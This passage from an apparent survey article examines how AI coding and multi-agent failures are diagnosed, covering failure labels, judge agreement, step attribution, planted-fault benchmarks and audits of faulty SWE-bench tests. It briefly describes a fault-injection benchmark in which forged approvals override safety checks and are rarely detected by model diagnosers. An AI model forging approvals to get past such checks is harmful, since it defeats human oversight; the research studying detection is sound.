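Raghavendra and colleagues don't give that average. If every audited session has at least one label, the average is at least 1. It can't be much above 3, because then bugs would appear in more than 100% of the failures. So bugs appear in between a third and nearly all of the audited failures, and missing user requirements appear in roughly 12% to 36%.

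Neither share tells a developer how many sessions a repair would rescue, because a session with a bug may also have another fault.

### Requirements that the user never revealed

When an agent follows the user's description but fails because the user never stated a requirement, Raghavendra and colleagues treat the failure as a likely error in the benchmark. In one task, the user asked for a function that checks whether the web address of a book cover belongs to an approved site, and said it should take two inputs, the address and a list of approved sites. The hidden tests also called the function with only the address and expected it to use a built-in list, which the user never mentioned. Every remaining error in that run came from calls that left out the second input.

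But the agent may be responsible for some of these failures. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user could raise anything else. Those sessions also fit the label's definition, since the agent never received the missing requirements. A more useful scheme would separate requirements the user had a chance to mention but didn't from those it couldn't mention because the agent had already submitted its work.

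Missing requirements could account for a noticeable part of the drop in the headline score. If at least 12% of Opus 4.8's failures had this label, missing requirements would affect about 9% of all its runs, compared with a 24-point drop in its score. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, and Opus's share may differ from the share for all five models.

Model judges can also be poor at spotting a simulated user's mistakes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, compared a judge's verdicts on the simulated user with those of one human annotator. The annotator found fault with the user in 10 of 100 trajectories, and the judge agreed with the annotator on 77. That sounds respectable, but a judge that never found any fault would have agreed on 90. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

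κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the annotator had each kept their own totals for each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. Kappa was only 0.142. These figures imply that the judge flagged about 21 trajectories, including only four of the ten that the annotator had flagged.

### How the choice of user changes the scores

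Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, which explained the requirements when the agent asked and had no instructions to hold details back. They had two models play the demanding user, and the benchmark's headline score is the average of the two. These are the shares of tasks resolved:

| Model | Complete requirements | Neutral user | Demanding user, played by Opus 4.7 | Demanding user, played by GPT 5.5 |
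|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

For the two leading models, most of the drop occurs even with the neutral user. When Opus 4.7 played the demanding user, the two models lost another four to seven points, or only three to five tasks out of 75. When GPT 5.5 played that user, Opus 4.8 did slightly better than it did with the neutral user. The results therefore don't show that the demanding user is harder in itself.

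The choice of user also changed which model came first. GPT 5.5 led by about three points when Opus 4.7 played the user, and Opus 4.8 led by about seven when GPT 5.5 played the user. As a user, GPT 5.5 inspected the code far more often than Opus 4.7 and spread its requirements over more messages. The researchers say that this improved the agents' final performance, but their table shows an improvement for only two of the five models.

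Both leaders lost at least 18 points with every user, so the finding that they do much worse in these sessions is fairly secure. The figure of about 25% is less certain because it depends on who plays the user. *UserSWE* (2026) notes that SWE-Interact relies on one fixed character and cites research in which the choice of character substantially changed the results.

### EvoCode-Bench: evidence packets and human review

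A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by fixing the user's messages in advance and having people check the labels. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) does both. Each of its 26 tasks is a series of 5 to 15 written requests, and the agent has to build on its own earlier code. After each request, tests check everything that is still required, and the first failure ends the attempt.

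For each round that an agent attempted and failed, the researchers assembled an evidence packet. It contains the current and earlier instructions, the test output, and extracts from the tests and the reference solution. A language model reads the packet, chooses one primary label, cites its evidence and states its confidence. It can also add secondary labels. The five labels are:

- missed active requirement, where the code lacks behaviour that is currently required
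- environment or tooling failure, where a problem such as a broken build keeps the tests from exercising the program
- regression, where a later edit breaks behaviour from an earlier round
- stale behaviour, where the code still follows a rule that a later request replaced
- context loss, where the agent ignored earlier files or decisions and a missed requirement doesn't explain the failure better

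The model has to answer "unknown" if it can't identify a cause from the logs. Shen and colleagues left unknown and low-confidence cases out of the percentages, and checked every label they accepted against the test output and the trajectory. They also relabelled 50 failures from a separate test in which agents attempted single rounds, and agreed with the model on all 50. With that sample size, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 93%.

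These labels are better supported than SWE-Interact's, and primary labels give shares that add up to 100%. But the shares cover only the failures clear enough to label. If lost context is harder to recognise than a broken build, leaving out uncertain cases makes lost context look rarer than it is. Readers therefore need to know how many cases the researchers excluded, which is why Kolli and colleagues recommend the coverage rate.

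Agreement is also easier to reach when labels are broad. In EvoCode-Bench, missed active requirements make up 87% to 90% of the labels for strong, middling and weak agents. An agent could get this label for overlooking a request, misreading it or writing a faulty loop. SWE-Interact's judge is meant to distinguish these causes. Those distinctions would be more useful to a developer, but they are much harder to make reliably, so perfect agreement on EvoCode-Bench's labels doesn't mean that a judge could make them equally well.

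The less common labels vary in sensible ways. Regressions made up 2.4% of failures when a request only added something and 11.2% when it corrected earlier behaviour. Stale behaviour made up 14.9% when a request overturned an earlier rule. The paper also gives 28.6% for stale behaviour among middling agents. That can't be a share of the same total as the 87%, so it presumably covers a smaller set of failures, such as those in later rounds.

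To test how much the agents' own earlier code contributed to their failures, Shen and colleagues also had them attempt each round starting from a correct version of the earlier work. The agents could then solve 57.0% of the rounds they had failed in the full sequence.

This figure probably overstates the effect. The count includes 2,931 failed rounds at round 7 but only 886 at round 1, even though few attempts reached round 7. It must therefore include many rounds that scored zero automatically because the attempt had already ended. At round 1, where there is no earlier code to replace, 15.0% of the failures were solvable on another attempt, which gives an idea of how much is luck. A fairer test would take only the first failed round of each attempt and rerun it several times, both from the agent's own code and from the correct code.

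### MAST and what agreement measures

MAST, the catalogue of 14 failure modes mentioned earlier, shows how researchers can develop labels from the trajectories themselves. To build it, Cemri and Pan (2025) used six annotators and 150 trajectories from systems in which several agents work together. The modes fall into three categories:

- system design, such as repeating steps or not recognising when the task is finished
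- misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message or acting against one's own stated reasoning
- task verification, such as stopping too early or wrongly confirming a bad result

Annotators labelled 15 trajectories over three rounds of discussion and reached a kappa of 0.88. A model judge's agreement with human labels was 0.77 with worked examples in its prompt and 0.58 without them. On systems not used to develop the catalogue, agreement was 0.79.

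The figure of 0.88 comes from annotators who had spent three rounds resolving their disagreements. New annotators working from the written definitions would probably agree less. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), another catalogue of failures, annotators began with a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because many cases fell between labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to a system in which one model consults a stronger one. In a manual check of 40 trajectories, people chose the same primary label as the judge in 35.

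As with SWE-RPG's judge, agreement doesn't show that a label identifies the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent runs the same database query three times. It may have lost the first result, received an error, or been checking whether the data had changed. Every annotator could correctly choose "step repetition" without knowing which of these happened, and each cause would need a different fix. Cemri and Pan themselves warn that similar symptoms can have different causes.

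One cautious response is to use labels only for comparing large groups of runs. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) does this after an audit in which its automatic labels matched the majority choice of three language models in 77% of comparable cases. But grouping runs only cancels errors that go in both directions. Suppose 40 failures are caused by bugs and 40 by forgotten requirements. If a judge mistakes one forgotten requirement in five for a bug and never makes the opposite mistake, it will report 48 bugs and 32 forgotten requirements. Bugs will look 50% more common than forgotten requirements, and adding more runs won't correct the error.

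### MAST on ITBench

Labelling successful runs as well as failed ones would have been a useful check on SWE-RPG. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, did this with 310 trajectories from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in running computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even with Gemini, a developer would usually have more than one possible cause to consider, although the article describes Gemini's failures as isolated.

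Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, report how often the same three models wrongly confirmed a bad result, which MAST calls incorrect verification:

| Model | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 43% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 94% |

By contrast, Gemini repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Someone who read only the failed runs might try to prevent repetition, even though it was more common in the successful ones.

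Incorrect verification is a more plausible cause, but GPT-OSS-120B made the same mistake in half its successful runs, so its presence in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. The link with failure may also be partly definitional, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has verified incorrectly, whatever led it to that answer. Sebin and colleagues are inconsistent about how serious the fault is, calling it the most prominent fatal flaw and then listing it among the faults from which agents can recover.

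Jha and colleagues also give a breakdown of all 14 modes and present it as coming from their own trajectories. But its percentages are the same as those Cemri and Pan published for other systems, so it provides no evidence about ITBench.

In one experiment, Jha and colleagues tested whether the order in which agents investigate a system affects their success, a possible cause of failure that MAST has no label for. They had the agents first follow paths leading from the symptoms to the source of the fault. The agents received no new data, yet the rate at which they were right in most of their repeated runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. The order therefore seems to matter, but the researchers needed to know the answer to choose it, and it may have given some of the answer away.

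## Who&When: finding the step that caused the failure

MAST's labels classify the mistakes in a run, but a developer also needs to know which mistake to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find that mistake. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, human experts named the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

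The agents were answering questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that call for web browsing and other tools. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. Its logs average 52 steps, and the longest has 130.

### What makes an error decisive

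Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ with a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest gets the label.

The decisive error is often harder to notice than its consequences. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The later steps are full of failed attempts to recover, so a reader looking for the error would probably blame one of those.

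If later steps are adjusted so that everything after a correction goes right, correcting the first mistake in a run will always rescue it, provided the task was possible. The definition therefore selects the first mistake, even if the agents recovered from it and later failed for another reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the point where a run first went off course in a way that led to the failure from the correction that would have avoided the failure.

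The three experts applied the definition by reading logs, not by correcting steps and rerunning the agents. They divided the runs equally, and each marked the labels they were unsure about, between 15% and 30% of the total. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. The process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

The labelling was careful, but each label began as one person's judgment, so the process doesn't show how often two experts would independently choose the same step. The instructions may also have conflicted. The definition favours the earliest decisive error, but Zhang and colleagues also describe annotators picking out the most severe mistakes when several agents had erred.

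### Three ways to question a model

The researchers tried three methods of finding the labelled step, mainly with GPT-4o:

- All at once: the model reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and decides whether it contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.

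These are the results when the model also had the correct answer to the question that the agents had failed:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

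Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent that caused the failure, with 53.5% accuracy, while going step by step was best for finding the step, with 14.2%. These figures, averaged over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer, are the field's usual baselines.

On the short logs, the all-at-once method did worse than chance at naming the exact step. But on the Magentic-One logs, it came within five steps of the labelled step 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step method.

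Combining the two methods raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs to 12.3%, from 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through that agent's steps one by one. This used about 149,000 tokens per log instead of 88,000.

### Exact-step accuracy in late 2026

By late 2026, several methods could find the exact step that caused the failure in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones. The methods differ in the information they receive.

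*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the evidence before a model reads it. A program works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or names that reappear. The model then receives the linked steps in detail, a short overview of the rest and the correct answer to the question. With GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA found the exact step in 46.7% of all 184 runs. The best of the ten earlier methods that the researchers reran with the same model reached 44.6%. The difference is only four runs, so CoLFA's clearer advantage is that it uses about 7,100 tokens per log instead of 20,600.

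Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did without both prompting and the correct answer. In their method, SOAP, a small open model reads the log, and a program scores how unusual its internal representation of each step is compared with steps from other failed runs. To counter the pull of later symptoms, the program passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on:

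final score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the step's own score, Bᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of later steps, and γ sets how much Bᵢ counts. The weights come from the model's attention to step i when it processes each later step. Passing scores back raised accuracy on the short logs from 39.2% to 47.6%. Computing the scores requires no labelled steps, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose γ and other settings.

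| Source and model | Correct answer supplied? | Runs tested | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, step by step | Yes | All | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | All | 54.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | All | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | No | Half | 47.6% | 34.5% |
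| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | About half | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | About half | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The table doesn't show which method is best. Opus's 39.3% is consistent with 11 correct answers out of 28, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low 20s to the high 50s. Zheng and colleagues may also have tested on easier logs, since their Magentic-One logs average 29 steps, compared with 52 for the full set.

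Better models explain only part of the progress. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original all-at-once prompt, it found the exact step in 3.4% of the Magentic-One logs, no better than GPT-4o. A prompt that guided its reasoning over the same complete logs raised this to 29.3%. A model's internal activations may also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier picked the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the same model with the best prompt. But the classifier learned from labelled runs, so some of its advantage may come from learning what labelled steps usually look like.

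*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 77.8%, but counts an answer as correct if it falls within three steps of the label. In a ten-step log, a program that always answered "step 4" would be correct whenever the label was in the first seven steps. Zhang and colleagues excluded the short logs from their own tolerance test for this reason. The best exact accuracy that Bi and colleagues report on the short logs is 38.1%.

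Long logs without a known answer are closer to what a developer faces when a live system fails. LongRCA is a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. Without being given the correct answers, CoLFA found the exact step that caused the failure in 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%.

### Three annotators, several plausible steps

Exact accuracy counts only one step as correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection, arguing that many failures have more than one reasonable explanation. If one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another would accept starting with code, they will see the run go wrong at different steps.

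To measure this, the researchers built MP-Bench from 289 runs by the same two kinds of team as in Who&When. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. The researchers ranked the marked steps by how many experts had chosen them, and kept the minority choices.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These shares count steps, so they don't show how many runs had several qualifying steps. They also make the disagreement look a little worse than it was, because a step that all three experts marked counts only once. About 35% of the experts' individual marks were on steps that no other expert marked.

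Some of the disagreement probably arose because some experts were stricter than others, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. Two experts might agree on the worst mistake even if one of them also marked five minor ones. MP-Bench is therefore good evidence that experts mark different steps as harmful, but weaker evidence that they would disagree as often about a single decisive error.

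A model's answer in MP-Bench is also a ranking, which the researchers build by running the model three times and counting how often it names each step. They compare the two rankings with a measure called nDCG, which gives more credit for placing widely marked steps near the top:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / the highest possible DCG

In the simplest version, gᵢ is the number of experts who marked the step in position i. Suppose three experts marked step 4, two marked step 9 and one marked step 2. A model that ranks them 9, 4, 2 has a DCG of 2 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39. The best order, 4, 9, 2, would give 4.76, so the model scores 4.39/4.76 = 0.92. If step 4 were the only accepted label, the model's first choice, step 9, would score 0.

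On this version of the measure, limited to the top five steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.80 on the runs by automatically assembled teams. Random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look incapable by accepting only one answer.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because it used newer models than the 2025 tests, combined three runs, and gave partial credit, any of which could have raised the scores. Scoring the same answers by both rules would show how much the single label matters. Later results on Who&When suggest that the single label isn't the whole explanation, because exact accuracy rose several-fold on some logs while the labels stayed the same.

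The ranking still makes sense for a developer, who can start with the step that every expert would question. In MP-Bench, asking three different models once each worked better than asking the best single model three times, so a second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different model.

### Two faults that are each enough

People can agree on every mistake in a run and still be unable to pick one as the cause of the failure. Suppose a team of agents builds the clinic's booking program. At step 3, the agent writing the specification leaves out the reminder emails. At step 9, the agent writing the code introduces the bug that drops the last row of the export file. Everything else works, and the task counts as complete only if every test passes.

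| Correction | Reminder test | Export test | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Step 3 only | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Step 9 only | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Both | Passes | Passes | Succeeds |

Either fault alone is enough to fail the task, so an evaluator who blames a fault only if fixing it would have saved the run will blame neither. If the evaluator instead blames the earliest error, the diagnosis will include step 3 but omit the export bug. A developer who trusts that diagnosis will fix the specification, rerun the task and see it fail again.

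Step 3 is also at fault under the definition in Who&When, but only because that definition adjusts the later steps. Correcting the specification is assumed to fix the coding at step 9 as well. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a decisive error more briefly, as one whose correction would recover the run, without specifying whether the later steps stay the same.

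*DeFA* (2026) takes a third approach, using a language model to judge whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued from the corrected step. In the clinic example, that depends on whether the coding agent would repeat its mistake. If it would do so half the time, correcting step 3 would rescue half the runs, which a yes-or-no label can't express. When several steps qualify, DeFA selects the one that explains the failure most directly, not the earliest. Bi and colleagues' tool similarly selects the error with the greatest effect on the outcome. They found that many of the tool's answers counted as wrong on Who&When were later steps in the same chain of events as the labelled step. A method can therefore lose accuracy on this dataset by following a different but reasonable rule.

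Asking the question separately for each failed test solves the clinic example. Correcting step 3 makes the reminder test pass, and correcting step 9 makes the export test pass, so each fault is decisive for its own test. This is another reason to report results by requirement as well as for the whole task.

When two faults affect the same requirement, correcting only one doesn't rescue the run. For instance, the specification might omit the reminders, and the email function would crash even if it included them. Evaluators then have to correct faults in combination and look for the smallest set that rescues the run. If they want to divide the blame, they can average each fault's effect over the possible orders of repair. With two such faults, the second repair always turns failure into success, and each fault comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the blame. But n suspected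 faults have 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination needs several runs to rule out luck. Testing five suspected faults with ten runs per combination would take 320 runs.

### Planting a known fault

Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by starting with a run that works and breaking it in one place. Guo did this to test people's diagnoses, and other researchers do it to test automated ones. Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata, a dataset of 303 runs, by taking successful runs and adding a fault that made each one fail. The original run shows that the task succeeds without the fault, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The evidence is less direct for some cases, because the researchers edited the logs instead of replaying the agents.

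Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, apply the idea to telemetry, the record of calls, timings, statuses and messages that engineers use to monitor running software. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, released in August 2026, uses five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates. A small program sits between each agent and the tools, models and other agents it calls. It can be told to return an error, delay a reply by 15 seconds, corrupt some data, send a task to the wrong agent or override a safety check.

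The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types:

5 applications × 5 inputs × 11 conditions = 275 runs

When a fault takes effect, the program records its type and location in a separate file, which gives the evaluators a known answer for every run. One type of fault has no location, so the program records only its type.

To keep the answer from leaking into the material that a model reads, the researchers strip out the markers left by the program and any field that would reveal the label. They also hide the folder names, because they had sorted the runs into folders by fault. Then they compare each faulty run with the clean run on the same input to check that the fault left the expected evidence. A repeated call, for example, must appear at least three times with the same tool and input. The check works less well for delays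 between agents, because normal variation in how long the receiving agent takes can hide the extra 15 seconds.

Diagnosis was poor even with this preparation. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, named the right type of fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% by chance. It named the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%. Its first choice changed in 48% of cases when the model was run again, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

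The average hides large differences between faults. DeepSeek listed a failed tool among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases, but an overridden safety check in only one of 25. A failed tool leaves an error message, while the forged approval used to override a safety check looks just like a real one. Also showing models the clean run helped them find faults that they could measure against it. It raised Qwen3-14B's detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points, but didn't help any model find the overridden safety checks.

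### From planted faults to natural ones

A tool that did well on AgentChaosBench might still do badly on ordinary failures. Every artificial delay lasts about 15 seconds, and the forced loops repeat a call with specially chosen inputs. Removing the labels doesn't remove these patterns, and a tool trained on such runs could learn them. The models in the study weren't trained on the benchmark, so this doesn't affect their scores.

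Each run also has only one fault, which comes from the agent's surroundings. Natural failures often begin with an agent's own reasoning, such as misreading a web page, and several mistakes may overlap. An injected fault may not make the task fail, since an agent can wait 15 seconds and then finish its work. AgentChaosBench therefore tests whether a model can find a disturbance, which is not always the cause of a failure.

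*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that planted errors are easier to locate than natural ones. Its program contains no language model. It learns from labelled failures which words and text fragments distinguish the faulty step from others in the same log. On Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When with 6,257 text logs containing planted errors, the program found the exact step in 90.9% of runs. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures, it found the exact step in 27.1%, even after training on other failures from that set.

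Besides having natural rather than planted errors, the TraceElephant logs are over four times as long on average, and there are far fewer to train on. Qwen2.5-14B, a model without special training, also did much worse on them, which suggests that they are harder in general. But RecordRoute's lead over Qwen shrank from an average of 26 percentage points across agent frameworks on the planted errors to three on the natural ones. Part of that drop could come from having less training data, and part from RecordRoute relying on traces that the planting process left in the logs.

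Two other tests by Duan and colleagues make such traces more plausible. When they hid the task and masked the content words in the Who&When Pro logs, the program still found the exact step 86.8% of the time. It evidently relied little on what the agents were discussing, so the planted steps may differ from the surrounding steps in form. On agent frameworks not seen in training, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step. A team that wanted to use a tool like this on its own agents would first have to label some of their natural failures, to train the tool and test whether it works.

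## When the test is wrong: merge reviews, benchmark audits and faulty evaluators

Looking for the step that caused a failure makes sense only if the run really failed. A test can reject correct work (a false failure) or accept faulty work (a false pass). Evaluators search the trajectory of a false failure for a mistake the agent may never have made, and they usually don't search the trajectory of a false pass at all.

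### Code that passes its tests but can't be merged

The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change and merge it if it meets their standards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares this kind of review with test results in its *Research Update* (2025). It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large projects. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. The agent couldn't see the maintainers' tests.

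The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 submissions, at most one per issue, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
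| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The tests rejected 11 of the 15 submissions, so only the four that passed can be used to measure false passes. None of the four was mergeable, but with so few cases, the true share of passing submissions that are mergeable could be as high as 60%. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready to merge, though it calls its estimates rough.

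Only one of the four did the wrong thing when run. The other three lacked tests, documentation or tidy code, problems that tests of a program's behaviour can't detect. Those three are false passes if the score is meant to predict whether maintainers will accept the code, but not if it is meant to show whether the code works.

In March 2026, METR published a larger review, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

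The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would also have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

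The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 29 points, large even at the low end. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so many of the rejected patches may have needed only a round of revision.

Reviewers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Better tests could have caught only the last two kinds of failure.

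METR also looked for false failures by showing the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. METR had not chosen these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

False failures are easier to find among the tasks that strong models keep failing. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious defects. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks based on larger changes.

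Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Pass rates on the new benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know how many of the remaining failures were real. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

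- Agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and examined the failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and accepted solution before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

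OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention. Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests require and that nobody could reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass, and misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The two reviews agreed on the kind of defect in 74% of cases.

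One task, which came from the Open Library project according to The Decoder, required the agent to write out a table of contents. The prompt's examples had one space before a divider, while the hidden tests required two. An agent that copied the examples exactly would fail.

The estimate of about 30% could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be too high, because the engineers saw only tasks already under suspicion. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to doubt the benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in one company's rankings, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the benchmark's makers later found a similar share of faulty tasks.

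### The makers' correction

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, published its correction in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | False failures |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | False failures |
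| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False failures |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | False passes |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, is more than twice OpenAI's 30%, but it includes 223 tasks whose only specific repair was to grading files. For example, some grading scripts ran a whole project's tests when only one package mattered. Excluding the grading and miscellaneous rows leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, though the categories match only partly.

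One of the strict tests came from *vuls*, a security scanner. The agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac, including one whose name the program couldn't read. Two agents used the name of the application's folder instead, as instructed, and reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample", because the accepted patch removed the ".app" ending. When Dan and colleagues added that rule to the instructions and reran five systems, all five solved the task, which no agent had solved before.

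A model judge found this defect by reading the trajectory, patch, test log and tests for each failed run, then attributing the failure to either the model or the task. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that an earlier comparison of instructions, tests and accepted patches had missed. A capable agent can expose an overly strict test by writing a reasonable solution that nobody anticipated.

A claim that the test is wrong also needs checking. The two audits flagged 200 tasks in all, and the engineers decided that 45 of those had been flagged wrongly. The engineers also checked their own repairs. Someone who had seen neither the original task nor the accepted patch wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the engineers kept the repair only if that solution passed.

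Dan and colleagues changed instructions to match tests, and almost never changed tests to match instructions. They argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Adding a rule to the instructions also changes what it measures, because an agent no longer has to notice that the rule might be needed. But when nothing in the project would lead a developer to the rule, it is fairer to state it.

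Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. The rise from earlier scores comes partly from removing faulty tasks and partly from better models, so it doesn't measure how many earlier failures were false.

### Disagreement about lenient tests

The correction mostly addressed false failures, but an earlier audit found that lenient tests were the most common problem. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, reports this result from 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task asked for registration without an email address, but the tests supplied an address every time. The post also describes a test that required a wrong answer. It checked an "is not one of" rule with the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, and expected the result to be false.

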